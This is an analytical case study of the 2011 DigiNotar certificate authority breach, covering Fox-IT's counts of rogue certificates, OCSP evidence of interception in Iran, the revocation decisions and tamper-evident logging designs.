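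The absence of CRLs did not rule out misuse of a server either. An employee might have activated a key briefly for ordinary work, and Fox-IT pointed out that the intruder could have left instructions on the server to issue rogue certificates as soon as that happened. Taxi-CA, which issued certificates for a taxi registration project, had no automatic CRLs, and its log shows no activity between 16 June and 11 July. But the browser cache shows that the intruder was on that server in the first hour of 2 July, and Fox-IT found serial numbers there that it could not match to any certificate.

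### The card in the vault

Fox-IT made an exception only for CCV, whose authorities issued certificates for electronic payments in shops. According to DigiNotar, the smartcard for these authorities was in a vault throughout the break-in, so nobody could have activated their keys.

The server's records are consistent with this. CCV-CA's log shows no activity between 17 June and 22 July, and the server produced no automatic CRLs. But the intruder had also accessed CCV-CA, so without the card, its empty log would be no better evidence than the log on Taxi-CA.

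The exception therefore depends on DigiNotar's own account. Hoogstraaten and colleagues write that the card had "reportedly" been in the vault, and they cite no register or other document to confirm it. They also leave open whether one smartcard could activate more than one key, and whether the system could restart and activate keys without anyone present. DigiNotar apparently used a single card for all the authorities on CCV-CA, which suggests that a card was not always tied to one key. If another card or an unattended restart could have activated CCV's keys, the location of this card would prove much less.

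Even so, DigiNotar's statement was better evidence than anything on the eight servers, because the intruder could not have moved a card in or out of a vault over the network. Fox-IT accepted the statement and concluded that the intruder could have misused every other authority key DigiNotar managed.

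## Counting the rogue certificates

Fox-IT could rule out misuse only for CCV's keys. For all the others, it tried to list what the intruder had signed, and it counted 531 rogue certificates from entries in the logs of two servers. It never found 198 of those certificates. It also had 236 serial numbers that it couldn't match to any certificate in DigiNotar's databases. Many of those numbers probably belong to the missing certificates, but nobody could work out which ones, and the true total is unknown.

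### 531 log entries

The entries date from three days in July. On 10 July, Relation-CA issued 85 rogue certificates and Public-CA issued 198. Public-CA issued another 124 in a burst on 18 July and 124 more on 20 July, bringing the total to 446 for Public-CA and 531 for both servers.

Fox-IT recognised these certificates by their names. Most of the certificates without an order in DigiNotar's back office had names that no customer of a small Dutch CA would have requested, so Fox-IT looked for more names like them and ended up with 53. Of these, 46 were website names, including www.cia.gov (25 certificates) and a wildcard name covering all the subdomains of google.com (26). The other seven were names of certificate authorities, such as "Thawte Root CA", and appeared on 187 certificates. A few names were messages. For example, RamzShekaneBozorg.com was not a real website, and the name is Farsi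 for "great cracker", according to *DigiNotar Damage Disclosure*, a post by the Tor Project, which makes anonymity software.

This method finds only certificates with conspicuous names. If the intruder had also signed a certificate for an ordinary Dutch company, its log entry would have looked like a normal order and would have had no serial number to check against the back office's records.

Two certificates for the website of the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân are a likely example. The Public-CA server issued them during the intruder's apparent experiments, using the keys of two different authorities. The site's name isn't among Fox-IT's 53 names, so the 531 certificates don't include these two. They were probably harmless, because a certificate request contains the customer's own public key and the intruder is unlikely to have had the matching private key. But they suggest that he could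 get certificates with ordinary names, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues say that other certificates from the period may also have been fraudulent.

Fox-IT was right to count both the burst of 18 July and the burst of 20 July. DigiNotar said that the second burst only repeated the first, but the copies were separate certificates. DigiNotar sent the Tor Project a list of twelve certificates for torproject.org, six from each burst, and the Tor Project's *The DigiNotar Debacle, and what you should do about it* gives a different serial number for each. DigiNotar also said that the second burst never left its network. If that is true, the intruder received at most 407 of the 531 certificates.

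The script containing the intruder's message also included two lists of 113 signing requests each. Those 226 requests can't account for 446 certificates, so the lists can't be used to check the count.

### 198 entries without a certificate

To get the serial numbers for revocation, Fox-IT looked for the certificates in the databases on the CA servers. It searched the current files, the backups and any deleted files it could recover.

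The best link between a log entry and a particular certificate was an MD5 checksum, a short code computed from a piece of data. The certificate software wrote the checksum in both the log entry and the certificate's database record, so Fox-IT could try to match the two. But Fox-IT never found out what data the software had used to compute it, only that it wasn't the certificate file in either of the usual formats. Once a database record was gone, the checksum in the log was of little use, because Fox-IT couldn't compute the checksum of a certificate from another source to find the matching log entry. It also couldn't work out a checksum from a serial number.

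Fox-IT found 332 of the 531 certificates in the databases. It knew of one more, the Google certificate used in Iran, because a Gmail user had posted it online. The remaining 198 entries had neither a certificate nor a serial number.

| Authority | CA server | Log entries | Certificate known | No certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar Public CA 2025 | Public-CA | 184 | 1 | 183 |
| DigiNotar Cyber CA | Public-CA | 108 | 107 | 1 |
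| DigiNotar Extended Validation CA | Public-CA | 98 | 84 | 14 |
| DigiNotar Public CA - G2 | Public-CA | 56 | 56 | 0 |
| Koninklijke Notariele Beroepsorganisatie CA | Relation-CA | 67 | 67 | 0 |
| Stichting TTP Infos CA | Relation-CA | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Total | | 531 | 333 | 198 |

Public-CA issued 198 certificates on 10 July, which is also the number missing. The exact match is partly a coincidence. The two groups can't be identical, because Public-CA issued the Google certificate that evening and it isn't missing. But they probably overlap almost completely, because Fox-IT recovered 247 certificates from Public-CA's databases, one fewer than the server issued in the two later bursts. The Tor certificates also fit this explanation. DigiNotar could list all twelve from the bursts, but Fox-IT counted 14 log entries for that site.

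If that is right, nearly every certificate that the intruder got from Public-CA on his first evening disappeared from its database, while those from the later bursts stayed. He may have cleaned up only after the first evening, and even then not thoroughly, since all 85 certificates from the same day were still on Relation-CA.

### 236 serial numbers without a certificate

The certificate software kept a second database that contained only serial numbers. Fox-IT assumed it held the number of every certificate the software had issued, including the rogue ones. The Google certificate's number had turned up only in a deleted copy of this database, so the numbers of other missing certificates might have been there too.

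For each server, investigators collected the serial numbers from every copy of this database that they could find or recover (set A). They also collected the serial numbers of all the certificates in the main database, again including deleted copies (set B). Removing B from A left the serial numbers that had no certificate. As a further check, they compared these with DigiNotar's exported list of all issued certificates.

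| CA server | Certificates in the main database | Serial numbers without a certificate | Rogue log entries without a serial number | Numbers left over, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-CA | 46,101 | 203 | 198 | 4 |
| Taxi-CA | 1,348 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Root-CA | 73 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Qualified-CA | 23,621 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Relation-CA | 11,671 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nova-CA | 37,868 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test-CA | 3,111 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
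| CCV-CA | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 123,829 | 236 | 198 | 37 |

Hoogstraaten and colleagues don't work out the last column, but it follows from their figures. Their list of the 203 numbers on Public-CA includes the Google certificate's, which leaves 202. If each of the 198 log entries without a certificate accounts for one of those, four are left:

203 − 1 − 198 = 4

The logs of Taxi-CA, Root-CA and Qualified-CA show no rogue certificates, so they do not account for any of the 33 serial numbers there. At least 37 serial numbers therefore have no log entry.

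This is a minimum because it assumes that every entry matches a serial number. If none did, 202 numbers would be left on Public-CA and 235 in total. A nearly complete match is much more likely, since it would be an odd coincidence for the server's counts of missing certificates (198) and unexplained serial numbers (202) to be so close.

A serial number without a certificate isn't proof of a rogue certificate. The software might have assigned a number to a request and kept it after someone aborted the request, or an error might have produced stray numbers. Fox-IT also couldn't establish when the software stored the numbers, so some may date from before the break-in.

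Ordinary errors don't explain the pattern very well, though. Nova-CA had 37,868 certificates and no unexplained numbers, while Root-CA had only 73 certificates and seven unexplained numbers. Test-CA, where staff may well have abandoned requests, had no unexplained numbers either. Nova-CA and Test-CA are also the two servers on which Fox-IT found no trace of the intruder. On Root-CA, he was trying out request forms on 2 July, and his failed attempts could have left numbers behind without producing certificates. The comparison may be uneven, however, because Fox-IT found deleted database files on several servers but doesn't say which, and a server without any would have had fewer places for stray numbers to turn up.

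Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought it plausible that most or even all of the 236 numbers came from rogue certificates, partly because outside computers had queried DigiNotar's OCSP server about five of them.

The two numbers on Qualified-CA were the most worrying for the Dutch state. Prins suggested in the interim report that the software might have generated the numbers without using them, or that a bug had produced them, but he couldn't rule out that they belonged to rogue certificates. The database didn't record which authority a number belonged to, so Prins listed eight that might have issued the two certificates, if they existed. Two of the eight issued government certificates, and two others were only for trials.

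### Why 568 isn't the total either

Adding the 37 leftover numbers to the 531 log entries gives 568. This is too high if some of the 37 never belonged to a certificate, and too low if some of the 198 entries don't match any of the recovered numbers. If every unexplained number belonged to a real certificate, the total would be between 568, if all 198 entries match recovered numbers, and 766, if none do.

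The true total could be higher than 766. Comparing serial numbers reveals a certificate only if its number was in a file Fox-IT recovered, and the logs had gaps of several hours. The OCSP server also received queries about serial numbers that were in none of the recovered files. The 531 is best treated as a fairly reliable minimum, since the intruder is unlikely to have forged entries.

### The counts published in 2011

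The first public clue to the number of rogue certificates came on 30 August, when Google added 247 DigiNotar certificates to Chrome's built-in blocklist. Softpedia doubted that the intruder had made so many, since the Comodo breach had added only ten to the list. Fox-IT also recovered 247 certificates from Public-CA's databases, although no source confirms that they were the same ones.

A day later, a VASCO director told a Dutch news site that there were "dozens" of fake certificates (Frantzen, 2011, *DigiNotar breach*). DigiNotar had revoked 332 in July.

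DigiNotar had also said that all the rogue certificates came from a single authority, Public CA 2025. Frantzen expected dozens of revocations for 19 July when he downloaded that authority's revocation list, but he found only two. Fox-IT's breakdown by authority explains the difference. DigiNotar had found hardly any certificates to revoke from Public CA 2025. The 332 certificates recovered from the databases all came from the other five authorities, and they are almost certainly the 332 that DigiNotar revoked in July.

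The figure of 531 appeared on 4 September, when the Tor Project published a list from the Dutch government and warned that the list was incomplete because DigiNotar's own records were incomplete. Prins gave the same number the next day.

The published figures differ slightly. Frantzen's breakdown of the government's list adds up to 532, because he has 130 revocations in the second round where Prins has 129. Prins also counted 19 certificates for twitter.com, while the final report has 18 and lists one separately for subdomains of azadegi.com. One entry on the list, which a reader quoted below the Tor Project's post, contains both names, so Fox-IT probably classified it differently the second time.

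### Copies of genuine certificates

A rogue certificate could have escaped both the search by name and the comparison of serial numbers if it was a copy of a genuine one. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought the certificate software might be able to issue a new certificate with the same name, dates and serial number as an existing one. Only the public key and the identifier derived from it would differ. The intruder could have used such a certificate to impersonate the real owner.

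Such a copy would not show up as an unexplained serial number, because the genuine certificate has the same one. Its validity dates could lie years before the break-in. A browser would accept the copy because it has no genuine certificate to compare the key with. Revoking the serial number would also cancel the genuine certificate.

DigiNotar itself showed that the software could reuse a serial number. When staff couldn't find the rogue Google certificate in their system on 29 August, they created another certificate with the same number and revoked that one.

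Fox-IT couldn't rule out copies of genuine certificates, though it doesn't report finding any. It could therefore no longer vouch for any certificate from the affected authorities, including those that appeared to predate the break-in.

### Certificates that could issue other certificates

The 187 certificates with "Root CA" in their names raised the worse possibility that the intruder had obtained an issuing certificate. The holder of an issuing certificate can sign further certificates, which browsers will trust because they trace back to a recognised CA. The intruder could then have kept making certificates on his own computer for any website, much as if he had copied a signing key.

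Whatever its name, a certificate can issue others only if a field called "basic constraints" marks it as belonging to a CA and another field permits it to sign certificates. Fox-IT checked the 333 certificates it had and found neither setting in any of them. The logs also had no entries for rogue issuing certificates. Prins therefore believed that the 187 were ordinary certificates with misleading names.

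That is probably right, but Fox-IT couldn't check the 198 missing certificates, and the 333 it could check weren't a random sample. Almost all the missing ones came from Public CA 2025, and Fox-IT had seen only one rogue certificate from that authority. Some software may also ignore the basic constraints field. Windows didn't strictly enforce another restriction when it accepted the program that ComodoHacker had signed with the Google certificate, although nothing in the certificate explicitly allowed its use for signing software.

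One of the pages saved by the browser on Root-CA, called "request-cacert", was apparently the form for requesting a CA certificate, which suggests that the intruder was interested in issuing certificates. Fox-IT found no sign in the server's log that he obtained a CA certificate, but his other activity that night was missing from the log too, and the server's seven unexplained serial numbers could belong to certificates of any kind.

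## Tracing the certificates in use and revoking them all

Fox-IT could not complete its list of rogue certificates from DigiNotar's own records. But a certificate is useful to an attacker only once a browser receives it, and in 2011 many browsers then checked with the CA that it was still valid. DigiNotar's log of these requests showed how widely someone had used the Google certificate. It also contained serial numbers missing from every database Fox-IT had recovered. The log could not show that the other certificates were legitimate, so the Dutch state and the browser makers eventually rejected nearly all of them.

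### The warning in Chrome

The Iranian who posted on Google's forum on 28 August used the name "alibo". According to eWeek, he saw the warning only on google.com sites, not on Yahoo or Bing. eWeek also reported that the warning went away when he used a VPN, which carries traffic over an encrypted link to a computer elsewhere. This suggested that someone was interfering with his connection to Google, not that Chrome or Google had a fault.

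Chrome warned him because Google had built into the browser a list of the certificates to expect from its own sites, a technique called certificate pinning. SANS, a security training organisation, says this protection for Gmail began with version 13 of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based. Other browsers accepted the certificate because a CA they trusted had signed it.

Pinning didn't depend on DigiNotar's records, which the intruder had deleted. But it protected only Chrome users, and only on sites whose certificates Chrome knew in advance. The lack of a warning on Yahoo therefore doesn't prove that nobody was intercepting Yahoo traffic.

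### 654,313 answers of "good"

DigiNotar's log contained the time, the authority, the serial number and the sender's internet address for each OCSP request. Fox-IT examined about 27 million requests from 1 May to the early hours of 30 August and looked up the country and network of each address.

The OCSP server had returned "good" for 654,313 requests about the Google certificate, from 298,140 different addresses. The first three requests came within an hour on the morning of 30 July, from an Iranian address that had also used the intruder's file-exchange page, so they were probably a test. Requests began arriving in large numbers at 3:05 a.m. on 4 August, and new addresses were still appearing when DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August.

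Hoogstraaten and colleagues date the first request to 27 July in their timeline of the attack but to 30 July, with a time to the second, in their analysis of the log. The later date is more credible. The earlier one may be a mix-up with DigiNotar's revocation of the rogue Yahoo certificate on 27 July.

DigiNotar could have discovered the break-in on the evening of 10 July, nine days before it did, if it had been comparing the serial numbers in its OCSP log with its orders. Someone using an Iranian address linked to the intruder first requested the status of that Yahoo certificate at 8:12 p.m., less than two hours after the certificate was apparently created. Twenty-two minutes later, the server received a request about another serial number that matched no known certificate. Fox-IT later recommended that other CAs compare their OCSP logs with their orders.

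Revocation may not have stopped the interception immediately. The log has 665,974 requests about the Google certificate, and the server answered all but 11,661 of them with "good". Those 11,661 probably came in the seven hours between the revocation and the end of the log. If so, people were still receiving the certificate at least as often as before, and some of their browsers may have ignored the answer that it was revoked.

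### Addresses and people

The published figures for Iran's share differ. Prins wrote in the interim report that over 99% of the addresses were Iranian. The final report's summary says 95% of addresses were, but its detailed analysis gives 95% as the share of *requests* (634,665 of 665,974) and mentions about 6,000 addresses outside Iran, which would be 2% of all addresses.

The detailed figures are compatible if about 98% of the addresses and 95% of the requests were Iranian. Each foreign address would then have sent about five requests on average, and each Iranian address about two. The difference could be explained by many people sharing the foreign addresses. Fox-IT inspected a sample of the foreign addresses and found mainly proxies, VPN servers and exit points of the Tor anonymity network, which Iranians could have been using.

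The 298,140 IP addresses give only a rough estimate of the number of victims. A family or an office can share one address, and one person can use several over a few weeks. Some addresses may belong to Chrome users whose browser checked the certificate but refused to open the page.

Other victims are missing from the log altogether. Internet Explorer 6, still in use at the time, made no OCSP requests. ENISA added that attackers could have blocked or faked requests. Someone who can redirect a person's Google traffic may well be able to block their OCSP requests too.

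A request in the log means that a browser received the rogue certificate, but it doesn't show what the attacker did next. He could have read the traffic while passing it on to Google, or shown a false login page to collect passwords. Prins warned that he could also have copied login cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in, and used them to open a mailbox later. He could then have reset the victim's Facebook and Twitter passwords by email. Fox-IT planned to give Google the addresses so that it could warn its users. Investigators would have needed Google's records to find out whether anyone had used stolen logins.

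### How the traffic reached the attacker

The attacker also had to direct people who typed google.com to his own server. Hoogstraaten and colleagues considered three ways he could have done this and thought DNS cache poisoning was the most likely. DNS translates a site's name into a numerical address. Local DNS servers store these addresses for a while, and someone who inserts a false one can misdirect everyone who uses the server until it expires.

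Their first argument for this is that requests rose in peaks and then suddenly dropped, as they would if false answers kept expiring. A permanent change to a central DNS server should have produced steadier traffic. Their second argument is that people using VPNs and Tor were affected too. Filtering equipment in Iran could not have picked out Google traffic inside these users' encrypted connections, but their computers might still have looked up names on a local DNS server. Alibo's VPN did protect him, perhaps because it used a DNS server elsewhere.

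The peaks are weaker evidence than the VPNs, because the attacker could have caused them by switching the interception on and off. Hoogstraaten and colleagues admit that nobody could determine how the traffic was intercepted without detailed knowledge of Iran's networks.

The interception method bears on who was responsible. The security researcher Peter Gutmann, summarizing the case on a cryptography mailing list, wrote that intercepting the traffic of so many Iranians was well beyond the capabilities of an individual hacker. His argument is most convincing if the attacker controlled equipment at internet providers. Cache poisoning doesn't require such control, so if Fox-IT is right about the method, the scale of the attack is weaker evidence of state involvement than it seems.

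### Nine unknown serial numbers

The log also contained requests about eight other serial numbers for which Fox-IT could find no certificate. The server received only 545 such requests and answered "good" to all of them.

| Serial number begins | Requests | First request | Last request | In a recovered database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0B41 | 214 | 10 July | 30 July | Yes |
| 009D | 2 | 13 July | 16 July | Yes |
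| 4423 | 63 | 17 July | 26 August | No |
| 7C75 | 231 | 17 July | 31 August | No |
| 417E | 16 | 18 July | 27 August | No |
| 6AD8 | 10 | 18 July | 25 August | No |
| 00E1 | 8 | 23 July | 30 July | Yes |
| 7A61 | 1 | 23 July | 23 July | Yes |
| 05E2 (Google) | 654,313 | 30 July | 29 August | Yes |

The last request about 7C75 is dated one day after the end of the log that Fox-IT says it examined. It may come from the monitoring equipment that Fox-IT installed at DigiNotar on 30 August.

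Hoogstraaten and colleagues suggest that the intruder was testing certificates or that someone was using them to intercept traffic on a small scale. Prins had also considered bogus requests, for instance from security researchers. That fits some requests he saw on 30 August about a rogue Tor certificate. None of them came from Iran, and the case was in the news by then. It fits the eight numbers in the table less well, because the first request about each one dates from before the end of July, when outsiders had no obvious reason to be testing DigiNotar.

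The four serial numbers in the database besides Google's most likely belonged to rogue certificates that someone was at least trying out. Bogus requests are an especially poor explanation, because the numbers are far too long to guess. Whoever sent the requests must have got them from a certificate or from inside DigiNotar. It is also less likely that the software had assigned the numbers to certificate requests that staff then aborted, since nobody outside would have received a certificate to check. DigiNotar's own staff might have made some of the checks, but the final report doesn't give the addresses they came from.

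The four serial numbers that were in no database are harder to explain. The first request about each one arrived within the same 26 hours on 17 and 18 July, and requests continued at a low rate until late August. Three of the four are two characters shorter than the rest, not counting the leading zeros in 009D and 00E1. If the software chose numbers of the usual length at random, only about one in 256 would be that short, so three out of four is unlikely to be chance.

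Hoogstraaten and colleagues don't comment on the difference in length. The requests may have been garbled, or the numbers may have lost characters when someone copied them into the report. The worst possibility is that the certificates came from other software that the intruder had connected to the HSM. DigiNotar's databases would then never have contained them.

### Copies that a status check cannot expose

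The log could reveal an unknown certificate only if its serial number was also unknown. Weimer (2011) explained why in *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail*, a message to another mailing list. An OCSP request identifies a certificate by its serial number and by hashes of the CA's name and key. It doesn't include the website's name or public key.

Suppose DigiNotar had issued a genuine certificate to a Dutch notary, and the intruder made one for another site with the same serial number. A browser that received the intruder's certificate would send the serial number to DigiNotar's server to check its status. The server would return "valid" because the notary's certificate was valid, and the log entry would look the same as one from a visit to the notary's site.

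Investigators could still notice such a certificate from the pattern of requests, for instance if thousands of Iranian IP addresses suddenly requested the status of a Dutch notary's certificate. Fox-IT monitored requests for unusual volumes and origins for this reason. But this wouldn't reveal an attacker who used the certificate against only a few people, perhaps in the Netherlands.

### Rejecting every unknown number

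On 29 August DigiNotar revoked the Google certificate by its serial number, which it knew only because the Gmail user in Iran had made the certificate public. DigiNotar had no record of the certificate but didn't need one, because OCSP identifies certificates by serial number.

DigiNotar could revoke a certificate by serial number only after someone had reported the number. For a few days, it revoked unknown numbers by hand as they appeared. From 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, its OCSP server returned "revoked" for every serial number that was not in the back office's records of valid certificates, so DigiNotar could revoke the intruder's certificates without first identifying them.

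A browser would still accept a rogue certificate if it didn't check the certificate's status or if an attacker blocked the check. Even a completed check would approve a rogue certificate whose serial number was copied from one on the list of valid certificates. The intruder could in principle also have added entries to that list, since Fox-IT counted the database server of DigiNotar's back-office application among the compromised machines.

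### Withdrawing trust without proof

Browser makers acted before they had a complete list of rogue certificates. In *Fraudulent \*.google.com Certificate*, Nightingale, Mozilla's director of Firefox development, announced new versions of Firefox that would reject DigiNotar's top-level certificate "because the extent of the mis-issuance is not clear". A browser that no longer trusts the top-level certificate rejects everything issued under it, including copies and certificates nobody has found. ENISA considered this the only remedy because DigiNotar's records were incomplete.

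As Hoogstraaten and colleagues quote it, RFC 5280, the standard for certificates and revocation lists, also requires that all certificates issued *to* a compromised CA be revoked once bogus certificates are detected. These certify the CA's own keys, so revoking them also stops its customers' certificates from working, because browsers can no longer trace them to a trusted source. The rule also applies when a compromise is only suspected, so the lack of proof that anyone had made a rogue government certificate was no reason to keep trusting the government authorities.

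Deciding which authorities to block was difficult. In the Mozilla bug tracker thread *Block additional DigiNotar certificate issuer names listed in Fox-IT September 25th draft*, briansmith asked Fox-IT and Dutch officials for the exact names and certificates of the authorities involved. He warned that without them Mozilla would probably block too much and make it harder for the Dutch government to move its services elsewhere. A colleague eventually established that the existing block was enough for Firefox.

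### What it cost the Netherlands

The cabinet withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on the night of 2 to 3 September, but it didn't have the company's certificates revoked at once. According to *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, a review by the Dutch justice ministry's inspectorate, ministers hoped that singling out DigiNotar and taking over its operations would keep browser makers from rejecting every certificate issued under the Dutch state, including those from other CAs. Meanwhile, customers would switch to other CAs in an orderly way.

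Microsoft nearly upset this plan because it intended to block DigiNotar on all Windows computers with an automatic update on Tuesday 6 September. Officials feared that this would interrupt payments, and they also listed the courts and bailiffs, public administration, social security and the police as at risk. Much of the danger was in automatic connections between computers, where nobody would be present to click past a warning. Microsoft was reluctant to wait, partly because it might fall behind other companies that had already acted, but it finally made the update optional in the Netherlands for a week.

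The delay left Dutch Windows computers without the optional update trusting DigiNotar for another week after the rest of the world had stopped. If the intruder did have a rogue government certificate, those computers could have accepted it during that week. The new OCSP rule would have blocked the certificate only where software checked its status and received the answer.

According to Gutmann, 58,000 certificates had to be replaced. In the second week of September, lawyers alone still had about 13,000 to replace, and seven teams of specialists stood ready to help municipalities. The vehicle registration authority lost contact with post offices for a time. Frantzen reported that the government suggested leniency for people who filed their taxes late because of the problems. But the citizens' login service was safely back in use by 6 September, and the banks reported no problems.

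DigiNotar's qualified and government certificates were revoked on 28 September, and most of the remaining public ones on 1 November. The exceptions were two private authorities for internal use and the certificates for BAPI, a tax administration system. According to Hoogstraaten and colleagues, the tax administration had taken extra security measures and accepted the remaining "minimal risks". It could make that choice for its own system, where it knew the users and could add other checks, but a browser maker can't do the same for every website.

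### For and against revoking everything

The best argument against total revocation is that it was certain to do damage, while its benefit was uncertain. Fox-IT never found a rogue government certificate, and a sudden block could have stopped payments and police systems. The rule also lets an intruder disable all of a CA's customers just by leaving enough doubt about what he signed. It may also be impossible to apply to a large CA. ENISA pointed out that Comodo had about a quarter of the world market, and that CAs of this size might be too large to fail.

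Keeping the certificates in use would have exposed people to a risk they could not assess. A citizen could not have told a rogue government certificate from a real one, and neither could DigiNotar. The Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie quotes one official asking at the time who would take responsibility for "business as usual" if it later proved unsafe. More time would not have helped much, because the missing records could not be recreated. A year later, Fox-IT still couldn't rule out misuse of the government keys.

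Much of the disruption came from poor preparation rather than from revocation. On 1 September, two days before the state withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, officials were still agreeing to ask public bodies which DigiNotar certificates they had and what they used them for. An organisation with an up-to-date list of its certificates and a second supplier could have switched much faster. The article *DigiNotar*, a study of the case as the first Dutch digital disaster, also lists the lack of an effective mitigation strategy among the weaknesses that turned the problem into a disaster.

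The Dutch Safety Board's *Investigation Diginotar*, published on 28 June 2012, examined how the government protected its digital communication with citizens. According to Computable's summary, the board found that many public bodies depended on secure data traffic to function, but that their administrators were much too distant from the problem and often left it off the agenda.

On balance, this supports revocation. If the administrators had planned for the loss of a CA, the state could have withdrawn DigiNotar's certificates with less disruption and without having to ask Microsoft for a week's delay. When a CA cannot show what its keys have signed, revoking all its certificates is the right response, though a short transition may be justified where an abrupt stop would endanger essential services.

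### The decline of OCSP

An investigator today would have much less OCSP evidence. Chrome stopped making routine OCSP checks for most certificates in 2012. Industry rules made OCSP optional for CAs in 2024, and Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of website certificates, switched off its OCSP servers in August 2025, though other CAs may keep theirs.

Let's Encrypt ended its OCSP service mainly to protect privacy. A CA can see from an OCSP request which site someone at a particular IP address is visiting, and Fox-IT used this same information to count the victims in Iran. With revocation lists, a browser downloads the whole list, or a condensed version from its maker, and checks the certificate on the user's own computer. The CA may see that someone fetched the list, but not which certificate they were checking. After an attack like the one in Iran, a CA without an OCSP server could not count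 the affected IP addresses, and it would receive no requests about serial numbers missing from its records.

Such a CA also could not revoke certificates it doesn't know about, as DigiNotar did on 1 September, because a revocation list contains only the serial numbers to reject. It would have to learn of those certificates from elsewhere, chiefly from public certificate logs, or ask browser makers to stop trusting the CA altogether.

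## Logs that show when they have been altered

DigiNotar's certificate software kept its log on servers that the intruder controlled, so Fox-IT couldn't tell whether a log that showed no misuse was genuine. The structure of a tamper-evident log lets someone detect changes to past entries. Researchers published designs for such logs in the 1990s, and browsers now rely on a more recent kind, public certificate logs. Each design would have helped Fox-IT answer some of its questions but not others.

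### Sending the entries to another machine

The simplest protection is to copy every log entry to a second machine that the intruder can't reach. Hoogstraaten and colleagues advise CAs to separate vital logging from their other vital systems, and suggest putting the log server behind a one-way gateway if secure logging is essential. A CA server can send entries through the gateway, but nobody can use the same connection to log in and delete them. The advice doesn't include a time limit, but the CA server would have to send each entry immediately, because an intruder can delete any that are still only on its disk.

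At DigiNotar, the log server would also have needed its own passwords, since a single login worked on all the CA servers. The intruder then could not have changed an entry after it was sent to the log server, or replaced the original log with an older backup, without creating a mismatch with the copy there. A clean log from Qualified-CA, the server for government certificates, would then have been much better evidence.

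A log that showed when it had been altered would not have helped DigiNotar revoke the 198 certificates that Fox-IT never found. The certificate software didn't write serial numbers to its log, so even a perfect copy of the log would have lacked them.

A second machine can also detect when entries stop arriving. Entries from Qualified-CA would have stopped at 2:13 a.m. on 2 July, when someone switched off its logging for eight hours. But silence can be normal, and the log of another server, Taxi-CA, shows no activity for more than three weeks. To make the difference visible, the software can write a short entry, called a heartbeat, at fixed intervals even when nothing has happened.

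With one heartbeat a minute, the log server could have raised an alarm by about 2:15 a.m., eight days before the first known rogue certificate and 17 days before DigiNotar discovered the break-in. Someone would still have had to respond early on a Saturday morning. DigiNotar had left its daily certificate check broken for some time, so it might have missed this alarm too.

### Chaining entries and erasing keys

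Some machines can't send out their log entries continuously. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey considered devices such as electronic wallets that contact a bank only now and then. They acknowledged that their method would be unnecessary for a machine with a constant, reliable connection to a trusted one. A CA server has the same problem whenever its connection to the log server fails and entries accumulate on its own disk.

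Their method relies on a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short code of fixed length. The same data always gives the same code, the slightest change gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the data. To chain a log, the software hashes each entry together with the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

If someone changes entry 3, then h(3) changes, and so does every hash after it. But anyone can compute a hash, so an intruder could hide the change by recalculating h(3) and every hash after it.

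Schneier and Kelsey therefore add a secret key. The server and a trusted machine elsewhere share a starting key, A(0). For each entry, the server uses the current key to compute an authentication code for h(i), which nobody can produce without that key. It then derives the next key from the current one and erases the current one:

A(i+1) = H(A(i))

Suppose an intruder takes over the server just after entry 1,000. He finds the key A(1001) and can calculate all later keys, so he can forge any later entry. But he can't work backwards to A(1000), so he can't produce a valid code for an altered version of entry 1,000 or any earlier entry. The trusted machine still has A(0), from which it can calculate every key and check every code. If an intruder arrives after the server has written an entry but before it has replaced the key, he can alter that entry too.

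The method works only if the server permanently erases its old keys. Fox-IT recovered deleted database files from DigiNotar's disks, and an intruder could recover a deleted key the same way. An intruder who found an old key in a backup could also rewrite every log entry from that key onward.

No such method can stop an intruder from deleting the whole log. Schneier and Kelsey point out that only hardware that can't overwrite its records, such as a recordable CD or a printer, prevents deletion. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who described his pursuit of a hacker in *The Cuckoo's Egg*, attached a printer to a network computer for this purpose.

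A chained log at DigiNotar would not have protected the entries Fox-IT needed to answer most of its questions. Everything it wanted to know about Qualified-CA happened after the intruder had reached that server, when he would have had the current key.

The older entries could still have been important for exposing backdated copies of genuine certificates, which Fox-IT couldn't rule out. If the log had contained a hash of each complete certificate, DigiNotar could have shown which ones it had issued before July. Browsers had no way to consult such a list, but a public body could have used it to check the certificates of the systems it regularly connected to.

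### Missing endings and missing hours

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, claimed that an attacker could not destroy earlier entries undetected. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, found an exception they call a truncation attack. An intruder can delete the most recent entries, which may well include traces of the break-in. The remaining hashes and codes are still valid, so the trusted machine can't detect the deletion unless it has the log's expected length.

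Heartbeats solve this by making the log's length predictable. Ma and Tsudik object that most systems log events as they happen and that writing entries at a fixed rate wastes resources. For a CA server the extra load would be trivial, since one short entry a minute adds up to 1,440 a day. They also describe an earlier scheme by Bellare and Yee, in which the server changes its key at the end of each period and records how many entries the period contained. This works as a slower heartbeat.

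During the gap on Qualified-CA, 479 one-minute heartbeats would have been missing. But an intruder with the current key could add them later with false times. To prevent that, the server has to send each heartbeat, or at least the latest hash and entry number, to another machine as it writes the entry.

| What the intruder does | Chained log kept only on the CA server | Latest hash also sent out every minute |
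|---|---|---|
| Changes an entry from before the break-in | Detectable | Detectable |
| Deletes the last entries before the break-in and lets the log end there | Not detectable without heartbeats | Detectable |
| Switches logging off for a night and later fills in false heartbeats | Not detectable | Detectable |
| Saves the log and its key, signs certificates, then puts the saved copy back | Not detectable | Detectable |
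| Keeps the heartbeats going but leaves out his own signatures | Not detectable | Not detectable |

On 2 July, a chain with heartbeats sent elsewhere would have proved that logging had stopped for eight hours, and the intruder could not have hidden the gap. But it would not have recorded what he did during those hours. The heartbeats would have been missing whether or not he signed a government certificate.

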